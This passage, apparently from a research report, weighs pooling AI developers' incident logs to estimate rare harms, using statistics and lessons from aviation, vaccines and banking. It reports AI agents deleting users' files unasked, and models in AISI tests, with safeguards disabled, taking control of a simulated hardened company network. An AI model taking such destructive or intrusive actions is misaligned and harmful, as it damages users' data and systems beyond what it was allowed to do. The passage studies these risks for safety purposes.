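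For 2 losses in 100 deletions at A and 10 in 2,000 at B, the p-value is about 11%, so an analyst would find no significant difference and pool the logs. Over many repetitions, the test would detect this fourfold difference in risk only about a third of the time at the usual 5% threshold, and 45% of the time at OpenAI's threshold. With 1,000 deletions from A, it would detect the difference more than nine times in ten, but A would then have much less need of B's log.

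Testing first can be worse than either always pooling or never pooling. In this example, testing at the 5% threshold has a mean squared error of about 2.6, compared with 2.07 for always pooling and 1.96 for never pooling. The test mostly rejects pooling when A's log happens to contain three or more losses, which makes A's own estimate too high. When A's log contains few losses, the analyst pools, and the pooled estimate is too low.

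A safer rule would be to pool only when there is positive evidence that the rates are similar. A's log has too few unasked deletions to provide that evidence for them, but it has 9,900 requests where the agent asked first, and B's has about 8,000. If losses after asking had the same true rate at both companies, say 1%, but B failed to record three-quarters of all its losses, A would have recorded about 99 and B about 20, a difference large enough for a simple test to detect.

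Passing such a check wouldn't prove that deletions nobody requested have the same results at both companies. The two maze agents that Déletang and colleagues studied had almost identical records until the researchers moved the reward.

### Choosing a rule when the companies differ

Sometimes a developer needs a good decision more than an accurate loss rate. Suppose being asked a question bothers users as much as a 1% chance of losing files. A's agent should then ask before deleting, because its loss rate is 2%, while B's should delete without asking, because its rate is 0.5%. The pooled estimate of 0.57% would lead both to delete without asking, which is the wrong choice for A because its users would bear a risk of loss 1 percentage point higher than asking is worth avoiding.

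Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, look for a rule that does tolerably well for every source. A rule's regret is how much worse it performs than the best available rule. They choose the rule whose largest regret, across the sources and mixtures of them, is smallest. In the cleanup example, always deleting has a regret of 1 point at A and always asking has a regret of 0.5 points at B, so between these two the method would choose to ask. That could suit a new developer that has no log and doesn't know which company it will resemble.

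The researchers simulated three sources with two possible actions and up to 500 records. On the first source alone, a rule trained on all the data together did badly, one trained on an equal amount of data from that source did best, and the robust rule came between them. When they tested the rules on a population that was 90% like the first source, with 5% from each of the others, the rule trained on the first source did worst and the robust rule did well. The experiment used only three random repetitions, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

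Their theory also shows the limits of pooling. If only A's population matters, the error shrinks with the number of A's records, no matter how many records the other companies add. If the population of interest isn't a mixture of the sources, the guarantee weakens by up to twice the gap between that population and the closest mixture. The gap is the largest difference in how well any one rule would perform in the two. The theory also requires every source to have tried every action in every situation. A's log would not meet this requirement if its agent never deleted photo folders without asking.

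### How quickly an old model's logs go out of date

A developer's earlier models are also different systems from its current one, although they usually had the same customers, tools and definitions of harm. Whether their logs still apply depends on the outcome being measured.

In ordinary chat, the rate of disallowed content seems fairly stable from one model to the next. OpenAI predicted from its replays of GPT-5.5 conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about the same amount on average. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, so even these changes could be due to chance.

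Destructive actions have been less predictable. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. Two months later, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. A developer extrapolating from GPT-5.5 and Sol would have expected Astra to be worse than Sol.

So far, systems have differed most sharply in what they are able to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of it in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks after publishing Sol's system card, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest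 cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error let the Astra models start further inside the network than intended. Even so, Sol's logs contained no successful intrusions, so reweighting them could not have shown what would follow a successful intrusion.

The two Astra models had the same success rate, but the median run time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A log that recorded only successes and failures would show no difference between them, even though a defender would have over a day less warning.

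The formula for partial pooling can help weigh A's old logs against a competitor's current ones. Suppose each release changes A's true loss rate by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After two releases, the combined change has a standard deviation of 0.7 points (√2 × 0.5), equal to the spread of developers around the group average in the earlier example. After four releases, it is 1 point, about the typical gap between any two developers. If A has a release every two months and the two logs are equally large, A's own log would take about eight months to become no more relevant than a competitor's current one.

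An analyst can make that calculation only if the log records the exact version that acted. OpenAI notes that the figures it publishes for an earlier model may come from a later version of that model than the one it launched. A year of records labelled with a single model name could therefore come from several systems.

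## How much does pooling help with rare and severe harms?

The losses discussed so far are common enough for a log of 10,000 requests to contain a few, but some of the harms that worry developers most are much rarer. If agents erase a user's entire drive once in every 2 million tasks on average, a developer whose agent has completed a million tasks has a 39% chance of having seen this happen. With five such developers, the chance that at least one has seen it is 92%.

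The case for pooling is therefore strongest for rare harms. Pooled results are also hardest to check for these harms, because the evidence is mainly an absence of reported incidents, and the data look the same whether incidents didn't happen or weren't reported.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent erases a drive with probability p on each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

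(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it as a reminder for surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications.

A developer that has run a million tasks without an incident can say with 95% confidence that its incident rate is at most 3 per million. If five developers each have a million such tasks, pooling their data lowers that limit to 0.6 per million, provided their rates are equal and their incidents are independent. The same calculation applies to companies that test driverless cars, with miles instead of tasks.

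If rates may differ between developers, the pooled data still limit the average rate to 0.6 per million. But all the risk could come from one developer, so the limit for each developer stays at 3 per million, the same as from its own log alone.

The claim is also fragile, because if one developer failed to record a single erased drive, the correct limit for the pool would be 0.95 per million instead of 0.6. Excluding bad performers can also make the limit too low, as an experiment with AI-written programs shows. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 69 programs to the same specification and kept the 48 that passed 200 random tests. Those 9,600 clean runs would imply an average failure rate of at most 312 per million. When they ran each program on a million inputs, the average was 387, and one program that had passed its 200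 tests failed 10,469 times.

For an action that a system rarely takes, n includes only the tasks where some agent took it. In a million requests, Developer A's agent would make about 10,000 deletions without asking, so a clean record would put the upper limit on the risk of such a deletion at 300 per million. Developer B's agent would make 200,000, for a limit of 15 per million. Combining the two logs would lower Developer B's limit only to about 14.

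The rule can mislead a developer that uses it to compare actions. A's agent asked first in the other 990,000 tasks, which gives a limit of 3 per million. Deleting without asking then looks 100 times as dangerous as asking, even though neither has led to an erased drive. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments.

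An estimate, as opposed to an upper limit, depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an X-ray contrast agent that caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one that caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. An analyst who expected the two to be about equally risky could arrive at an upper limit of 0.11%. Both calculations use the same patient results, so the 16-fold gap comes from the starting assumption. Other developers' past incidents could supply a starting assumption for an AI system, much as the group average does in partial pooling.

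### When five developers count as fewer than two

Medical researchers have a standard correction for observations that resemble each other, such as patients at the same clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the factor by which a trial has to increase its sample. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

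Here n is the number of observations, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If each developer's whole record is one observation and the five developers form one group, n and m are both 5. If ρ is 0.5, the five records count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67, independent records, and the limit on the rate rises from 0.6 to about 1.8 per million. Recruiting more developers hardly helps, since at that correlation even a hundred would count as 1.98.

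The formula was designed for averages, and it can overstate the evidence from clean records. In one model, there is a 50% chance that a common cause gives all five records the same result, and a 50% chance that the records are independent. The correlation between any two records is again 0.5. If each record is clean with probability q, the chance that all five are clean is 0.5q + 0.5q⁵. Setting this to 5% gives a q of about 0.1, which corresponds to 2.3 incidents per million tasks. That is not much lower than the 3 per million that one developer could claim alone.

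A developer's own records can be even more repetitive. Suppose one release in 100 has a flaw that erases drives in 100 of every million tasks, and the other 99 never do. The average rate is 1 per million, and the correlation between two tasks on the same release is about 0.0001. As evidence about releases in general, a million tasks on one release count as about 9,900 independent tasks, and ten million count as about 9,990. If flaws arise independently at different companies, a million tasks from each of five developers count as about 49,500.

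So a pool can be more informative about the risk of a developer's next release than any number of records from its current one. The developer's own log is much better for assessing the current release. A flawed release would have erased about 100 drives in a million tasks, so a million tasks with no erased drives almost rules out the flaw.

### Why AI systems might fail together

Incidents at different companies are correlated when they have a common cause. One contractor may build test environments or handle data for several developers, and the same contractor was involved in several of the agent incidents of 2026. Agents from different companies also install the same open-source packages and use the same command-line tools, so a faulty update can affect all of them in one day. Developers train their models on much of the same public text. Attackers reuse methods that work, and *Builder,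 Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure.

Tests of AI systems suggest that their failures are not independent. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

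*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for agents, the records of the best systems may become less independent as those systems improve. But the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often they fail together.

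*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, because forecasters' errors are also correlated when the same outcomes are hard to predict. For example, two forecasters who always answer "50%" have perfectly correlated errors.

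Systems from different companies still seem to share fewer failures than copies of one system do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs by majority vote on 224 problems. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The study covered bugs in short programs. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between harmful incidents at different AI developers, so the value of 0.5 used above is only an illustration.

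If five developers use the same package, their records are correlated, so five clean records are weaker evidence of safety. But the correlation also makes an incident at one developer more useful to the pool, because it is a direct warning to the other four.

### Losses larger than any in the pool

A lost folder and a destroyed company database each add one to an incident count. Banks have long pooled data on the size of their losses as well as the number. ORX, an association founded in 2002, collects data on members' losses from operational problems such as technology failures. Its first regular report covered 63,554 events at 36 institutions, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with total losses of €674 billion. The banks' total losses in 2025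 were the lowest in five years, yet the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

A few events can account for most of such a total. The trade publication Financial IT reported that banks submitted 568 losses related to the coronavirus pandemic by the end of 2021, with a median of €136,000 and a total of €3.4 billion. If the median and total cover the same events, the mean was about €6 million, and the smaller half of the losses made up at most about 1% of the total.

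To estimate losses larger than any in its records, a company has to assume that large losses continue the pattern of smaller ones. If a pool contains 40 losses above €1,000, and losses ten times as large appear to be ten times as rare, then about one in 1,000 of these losses would exceed €1 million. With only 40 losses, the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 1 in 120 to 1 in 8,500. A pool of 4,000 losses would narrow it to between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,240.

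The narrower interval is correct only if the pattern continues. A user losing a folder and a company losing its customer database to an agent's cyberattack may have nothing in common except that both are called incidents. If so, we could learn little about the attack from 4,000 cases of lost folders.

ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* lets banks exchange loss records anonymously and in a standard format, but a small bank still has to decide whether and how to scale a large bank's losses to its own size. One approach multiplies the loss by the ratio of the small bank's size to the large bank's, raised to some power. If a bank ten times as large lost €100 million, a power of 1 would reduce this to €10 million for the smaller bank, a power of 0.25 would reduce it to €56 million, and a power of 0 would leave it unchanged. Large banks handle larger transactions, which supports using a high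 power, but size may affect how often losses occur more than how large each one is.

How harm scales with an AI developer's size probably depends on the kind of harm. A company with ten times as many users as another should expect ten times as many erased drives, but each drive would hold about the same amount of data. A flaw that affects every user at once would do ten times as much damage in a single event at the larger company. Scaling both kinds of harm in the same way would misestimate at least one of them.

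### Near misses as a substitute

If severe accidents are too rare to count, a developer can count near misses instead. The idea dates to the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich studied workplace accidents and proposed a ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and 1 major injury. His original data no longer exist, so nobody can verify the ratio.

A near miss is a good substitute for an accident when the two have the same causes and differ only in how they ended. For example, if an agent wrongly deletes 200 folders per million tasks and backups fail once in 1,000 times, there would be 0.2 permanent losses per million tasks. Showing a rate that low from records without permanent losses alone would require a pool of 15 million tasks.

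The multiplication assumes that the backup fails independently of the agent's mistake. If the agent also deletes the backup in 1% of these cases, the rate of permanent loss is about 2.2 per million, or 11 times as high. A pool that recorded only restored folders would contain no evidence of these backup deletions.

The best evidence on whether near misses predict deaths comes from mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012, including the many that reported no incidents. In the year before a fatal accident, mines reported an average of 1.21 no-injury events per 200,000 hours of work, compared with 0.18 in other years. Each additional event was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the following year. Adjusting for hours worked and the numbers of different injuries reduced this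 to 2%. With the same adjustments, each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 37% higher odds.

Near misses therefore helped identify dangerous mines, but each one added little to what the mine's size and injuries already showed. The study also couldn't establish that preventing near misses would prevent deaths.

The mines also did not show Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 1. They reported 22,140 no-injury events (near misses), fewer than the 99,643 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days. This is probably because the rules require reports only of certain serious events, such as a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. An AI developer that adopted Heinrich's ratio would be relying on a figure that reflects another industry's reporting rules as well as its risks.

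Studies disagree about whether minor and severe events have the same causes. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) examined cases of Dutch trains passing a stop signal and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. Yorio and Moore cite other research that found different causes for minor and severe events, and a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio between them. In aviation, *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* used minor operational errors to predict when aircraft would come dangerously close to each other. This is useful evidence about near accidents, but estimating collisions takes a further step.

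In the AISI tests described earlier, two models with similar rates of minor rule-breaking differed on more serious attacks, so minor incidents may not reliably predict severe ones for AI agents. Near misses are likely to be most useful where developers can trace the steps from the mistake to the harm, as with deleted folders and backups.

### Harms that no contributor has seen

The rule of three applies to an incident that could have happened in the recorded tasks but didn't. If no agent in the pool had access to customers' cloud accounts, then n, the number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted one, is zero, and 3/n is undefined.

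A new ability can make old records irrelevant in the same way. Even 1,000 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardened network would have supported an upper limit of 0.3% on that model's success rate only, and would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success there.

Sometimes the pool contains evidence of a harm, but nobody has looked for it. If developers discover that an agent has been deleting backups, they can search old logs for earlier cases, provided the logs include the commands the agent ran. Summary counts made before the discovery would have no category for deleted backups.

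When the logs contain nothing relevant, developers have to build tests that try to provoke the harm. These tests can show that a system is able to cause the harm, but developers won't know how often it happens in customer use until customers use a system with that ability.

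## Have other industries learned from pooled failures?

Researchers have studied how airlines, railways, hospitals and banks learn from failures, mostly by checking whether performance improved after people's own failures or someone else's. Better performance doesn't prove that anyone correctly assessed an action they didn't take. A surgeon who becomes more careful after a colleague's patient dies may lose fewer patients without learning how dangerous the old technique was. These studies are therefore indirect evidence, and the safety data that some industries have pooled is a better guide to what analysts can estimate.

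### Own failures and other people's

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009, all using a then-new kind of bypass surgery in which the heart keeps beating. For each operation, the researchers counted how many of the surgeon's earlier patients had survived and how many had died, and did the same for the other surgeons at that hospital. They estimated how each count related to the next patient's odds of dying, adjusting for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

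| One more earlier case | Change in the next patient's odds of dying |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own patient died | 19% higher |
| Surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7% lower |
| Colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower |
| Colleague's patient survived | No detectable change |

Surgeons seemed to do better after their colleagues' failures and worse after their own. The researchers think this is because people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on what those people did, so they look for lessons only in other people's failures. Losing a patient did less harm to the later performance of surgeons who had more past successes, and in one version of the model the harm disappears after about 276 successful operations.

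The result for colleagues is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 7% lower odds to 0.3% higher, and the researchers couldn't observe what surgeons knew about each other's cases. They found no significant effect from successes or failures at other hospitals. This may be the study's most important result for AI developers, because a competitor is more like another hospital than like a colleague. However, the researchers did not measure any organised exchange between hospitals, so we can infer little from this result about what a deliberate pool could achieve.

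American railways provide some evidence that companies can learn from each other's failures. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aspired to, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. *My Accident or Yours* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) concluded that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they did so through outside agencies' recommendations and new regulations. If AI developers are similar, exchanging incident reports will do little unless someone also investigates the incidents and recommends changes.

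Banks seem to learn most from nearby failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that the failures and near-failures of local banks and savings institutions improved other American banks' chances of survival more than those of distant ones did. But a bank whose neighbour fails may also gain the neighbour's customers, which would help it survive even if it had learned nothing.

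Airlines seem to learn more from errors when the causes vary. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning From Complexity*, studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that accident rates fell more after errors with varied causes than after those with similar causes. They suggest that varied errors make a simple explanation, such as blaming the pilot, harder to accept. An earlier version, Haunschild and Ni's *Learning from Complexity* (2000), found that generalist airlines learned from other airlines' experience. Incidents pooled from several developers would probably have more varied causes than one developer's incidents, although that doesn't guarantee the same benefit.

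Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, found that satellite launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, which seems to contradict the surgery results. KC and colleagues speculate that the findings could be reconciled if launch companies dismiss the managers responsible for a failure. The people who remain would then be learning from someone else's mistake, even though the company is learning from its own.

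### Learning that appears in random data

These studies may disagree for a simpler reason. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that a standard method in this field can indicate learning where none exists. The method predicts the next result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures.

The problem would arise even for a cleanup agent whose risk of losing a wanted file stays at exactly 1%. If its log is divided after every loss, each stretch except possibly the last consists of successes followed by one loss. The loss therefore comes when the stretch's count of successes is highest, so a model that compares requests with the same number of earlier losses will estimate that successes increase the risk. But the overall risk is flat, and both counts rise over time. To offset the first estimate, the model has to estimate that earlier losses reduce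 the risk, which makes an unchanging agent appear to learn from failure.

Bennett and Snyder tested this on records of 41,704 liver transplants at 99 centres. They replaced the real results with random ones and ran the standard analysis. Each earlier death appeared to reduce the next patient's risk of dying within a day by 0.35 percentage points, when the average risk was 1.18%. In the real data, the apparent learning effect was about half as large, at 0.17 points.

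To avoid this problem, the researchers then looked only at whether a death affected the patients who came soon afterwards. Across about 111,600 transplants, a patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.8 percentage points higher if the previous patient had also died within a day. Learning from the first death should have lowered the risk, though a temporary problem at the hospital could have caused both deaths.

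A second fault makes chance results look statistically significant far too often. *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), which announces the paper's prize, warns that research on mergers and alliances may have the same problems.

Bennett and Snyder list the surgery, launch, railway and airline studies as using similar methods. They don't claim that any of the findings are false, because each study used different adjustments. The launch result is hard to trust, since the flaw alone would create the appearance of learning from failure. The flaw is a less likely explanation for how surgeons responded to their own failures, because that result runs in the opposite direction. Counts of colleagues' failures might have the same problem, since each surgeon's failures are included in their colleagues' counts, but nobody seems to have checked.

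These studies do not establish how much organisations learn from other organisations' failures, or whether they learn more from those failures than from their own. The studies are weak support for the claim that pooling data would make AI systems safer.

### What three safety pools can estimate

Data pools differ in whether they record occasions when nothing went wrong, which determines what analysts can do with them. Two American aviation pools and one vaccine pool illustrate most of these differences.

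| Pool | What contributors provide | What analysts can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Written accounts of problems | How a hazard arises, but not how often |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Flight data, including data from uneventful flights, and reports | How often warnings occur on different routes or after different manoeuvres |
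| Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) | Medical records of known numbers of vaccinated people | How often harm follows each vaccine, and the difference between vaccines |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a failure to share a near miss. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run ASRS for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and pilots and controllers from any company can report to it.

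In 1981, the NASA researchers Charles Billings and Edmund Cheaney examined 28,000 of these reports and found that over 70% involved a problem in passing information from one person to another. A single airline would have struggled to discover this because, when a pilot and a controller misunderstand each other, the airline knows what its pilot heard but the controller's employer knows what the controller meant. Records of AI incidents can be similarly split between the company that makes the model and the company that sells the product built on it.

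ASRS doesn't record exposure, and people may be readier to report a misunderstanding than a lapse in skill, so the 70% figure doesn't show that poor communication causes 70% of the danger in aviation. In the cleanup agent's case, a similar pool could reveal that agents sometimes confuse two folders with the same name, but not whether asking first would reduce the harm.

The FAA and the airlines started ASIAS in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the airlines' data as a trusted third party so that competitors don't see each other's records. An early ASIAS study found clusters of terrain warnings, which tell a crew that the aircraft is too close to the ground, near high ground in northern California. An airline looking only at its own flights might have blamed its pilots. When crews from several airlines get warnings in the same place, the route is a more likely cause.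 The FAA changed procedures in the area.

Flight data can also help airlines study actions that pilots rarely take. If an aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the crew is supposed to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research group, has estimated that crews do so in only about 3% of these cases. An airline with 1,000 such approaches would have records of about 30 abandoned landings, while 20 airlines of that size would together have about 600. This is the same gain in precision that Developer A gets from pooling.

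The comparison could still mislead, because crews may abandon the landing mainly when the approach looks worst, which would make trying again look more dangerous than it is. Analysts could partly correct for this with the recorded speed and height, but they couldn't see everything the crew saw. Crashes are also so rare that most comparisons have to use warnings or hard landings instead.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) comes closest to the kind of assessment that AI developers want. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run it with large healthcare organisations since 1990. The organisations keep their patients' records and share the results of common analyses, an approach similar to the federated methods described earlier.

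American doctors can protect a one-year-old against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with one combined injection or with two separate ones at the same visit. Nicola Klein and colleagues used VSD data to compare 83,107 children who received the combined injection with 376,354 who received two. In 2010, they reported that seizures caused by fever were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after the combined injection, or one extra seizure for every 2,300 children who received it. Each child received only one of the two treatments, so this figure estimates what would have happened, on average, if doctors had chosen the other.

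Pooling mattered here because seizures are rare. The figures work out to about 4.3 seizures per 10,000 children after separate injections and 8.6 after the combined one. A healthcare organisation with a tenth of the children would have expected about 7 seizures after the combined injection, compared with 3.6 if that injection were no riskier than separate ones. The organisation would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. One with half the children could probably have detected it alone, so a very large AI developer might also manage without pooling data when the action is common in its own logs.

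The estimate depends on the two groups of children being otherwise similar. If doctors chose between the combined and separate injections according to what was in stock, the comparison would be close to a randomised experiment. If they gave separate injections to children who had previously had seizures, the combined injection would look safer than it is. Pooled AI data has the same weakness unless the logs record how likely the system was to choose each action and what information influenced the choice.

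### Did the pools reduce accidents?

Aviation's reporting systems may have helped make flying safer, but falling accident rates are poor evidence that they did. People often give these systems part of the credit for aviation's safety record. Kelley (2025), for example, writes that the aviation reporting system helped make flying the safest form of travel in the United States.

A joint group of government agencies and aviation companies reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS began in 2007, so it can't have caused most of that fall. ASRS could have contributed, but it had already been running for over 20 years by 1998, and aircraft, terrain-warning equipment and pilot training all changed over the same period. To separate the effect of ASRS from these changes, researchers would need to compare similar airlines whose pilots could not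 use it, and there were none.

Copying the aviation design doesn't guarantee a similar safety record. NASA also runs a version in which railway workers report close calls, and it went through seven years of pilot programmes. Kelley reports that more than 1,000 trains have derailed in the United States every year for the past decade. That total includes railroads that didn't take part, so it doesn't prove that the reporting system failed.

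Researchers can more easily estimate what the vaccine pool could have prevented. If a million children received separate injections instead of the combined one, about 430 fewer seizures would be expected. In 2008, after early results from VSD, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines withdrew its preference for the combined injection. Researchers would still need to know how many doctors changed their choice because of this, but they can multiply that number by a measured effect. They can't make a similar estimate for an ASRS report, because no one knows how many crashes would have followed if pilots hadn't read it.

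Even a well-measured improvement may have little to do with learning from pooled failures. Wei and Heim cite a study of American rules that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state authorities. Complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred companies from unsafe practices. A reporting rule for AI developers could reduce harm in the same way even if nobody analysed the reports.

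### Design lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have official or company systems in addition to independent incident databases. Existing AI incident databases are mostly independent, and Wei and Heim argue that such databases need support from companies and governments to contribute much to safety.

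A comparison of reporting systems in other industries suggests separating learning from punishment. Systems that try to do both are rare, because people are less willing to report a mistake to an organisation that could fine them for it. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it can offer people who report mistakes anonymity and some legal protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no power to regulate. Companies cooperate with it partly because cooperating gives them access to information about the accident.

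Anonymity makes incident rates harder to estimate, though. If a pool removes the developer's name and the model version from an incident report, analysts can't match the incident to the number of requests that version handled. ASIAS is a better template for pooling AI logs than anonymous reporting, because a trusted third party can keep incidents linked to request counts while publishing only combined results.

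Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. In a European survey, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Someone who loses files to an AI agent will probably complain to the company that sold the agent, which may not be the company that trained the model. A pool limited to model developers would miss many of these complaints.

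Analysts can also use overlapping reports to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. In the wildlife-collision database mentioned earlier, air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Suppose users of a cleanup agent report 60 losses, the developer's monitoring finds 50, and 30 appear in both lists. The users reported 30 of the 50 losses that monitoring found, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all losses, the true total is 60 / 0.6, or 100, although the two lists together contain only 80. The true total would be higher if users tend not to notice the losses that monitoring misses.

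Finally, the rules have to specify exactly what companies must report. American carmakers found ways to avoid handing over documents about safety defects when the requirements were unclear. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short initial report that the company can later correct and extend. This approach would also suit counterfactual assessment, because an investigator may need weeks to work out what an agent saw and which other actions it could have taken.

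### What carries over to AI

AI developers have a clear advantage over hospitals and airlines because software can record every action automatically. ASRS depends on pilots noticing their mistakes and taking the time to write about them. A developer can save uneventful requests as well as harmful ones, so it could build something like ASIAS or VSD without first relying on written reports.

It can also gather data much faster. An agent that made 10,000 unrequested deletions a day would take just over eight days to make as many deletions as there were children in the VSD study who received the combined injection.

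However, aviation and medicine study products that rarely change. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a pilot's report about a confusing switch can remain useful for years. A vaccine's manufacturer can't change its formula without approval, and every child in the study received one of a few fixed products. AI developers replace their models every few months and can change an agent's instructions or tools at any time. If users take a month to discover missing files and the developer replaces the model after two months, only the deletions from the model's first month will have complete results when it is replaced.

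Outcomes are also harder to recognise with AI agents. Doctors knew roughly how soon after vaccination to look for seizures and could confirm them from medical records. No record shows whether a user wanted a deleted file, and the harm from a leaked password could appear a year later in a system that the agent never accessed.

Some hazards lie outside the model, and records of these should stay useful for longer. The terrain near Oakland was dangerous for every airline's crews, and it would have been just as dangerous for new pilots. Similarly, if a storage service deletes a customer's backups along with the original files, a mistaken deletion will be permanent whichever agent makes it. A pooled record of this behavior would stay useful until the service changes, even if every developer in the pool had replaced its model by then.

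## What has shared crash data shown about driverless cars?

Since 2021, companies that run driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes most of what they send. These reports are probably the closest thing to a working incident pool for AI systems from competing developers.

### What companies have to report

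NHTSA's rule, the Standing General Order, applies to named companies, including carmakers such as Ford and suppliers of driving software such as Mobileye. A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the software handed control to a person just before impact.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

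This version took effect in June 2025. Before that, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and eventually report every other crash, however slight. They also had to file a statement for any month in which they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the changes reduced the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. But analysts can no longer compare crash counts from before and after the change. And if a company files nothing for a month, outsiders can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them.

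The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA has announced plans for a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*.

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

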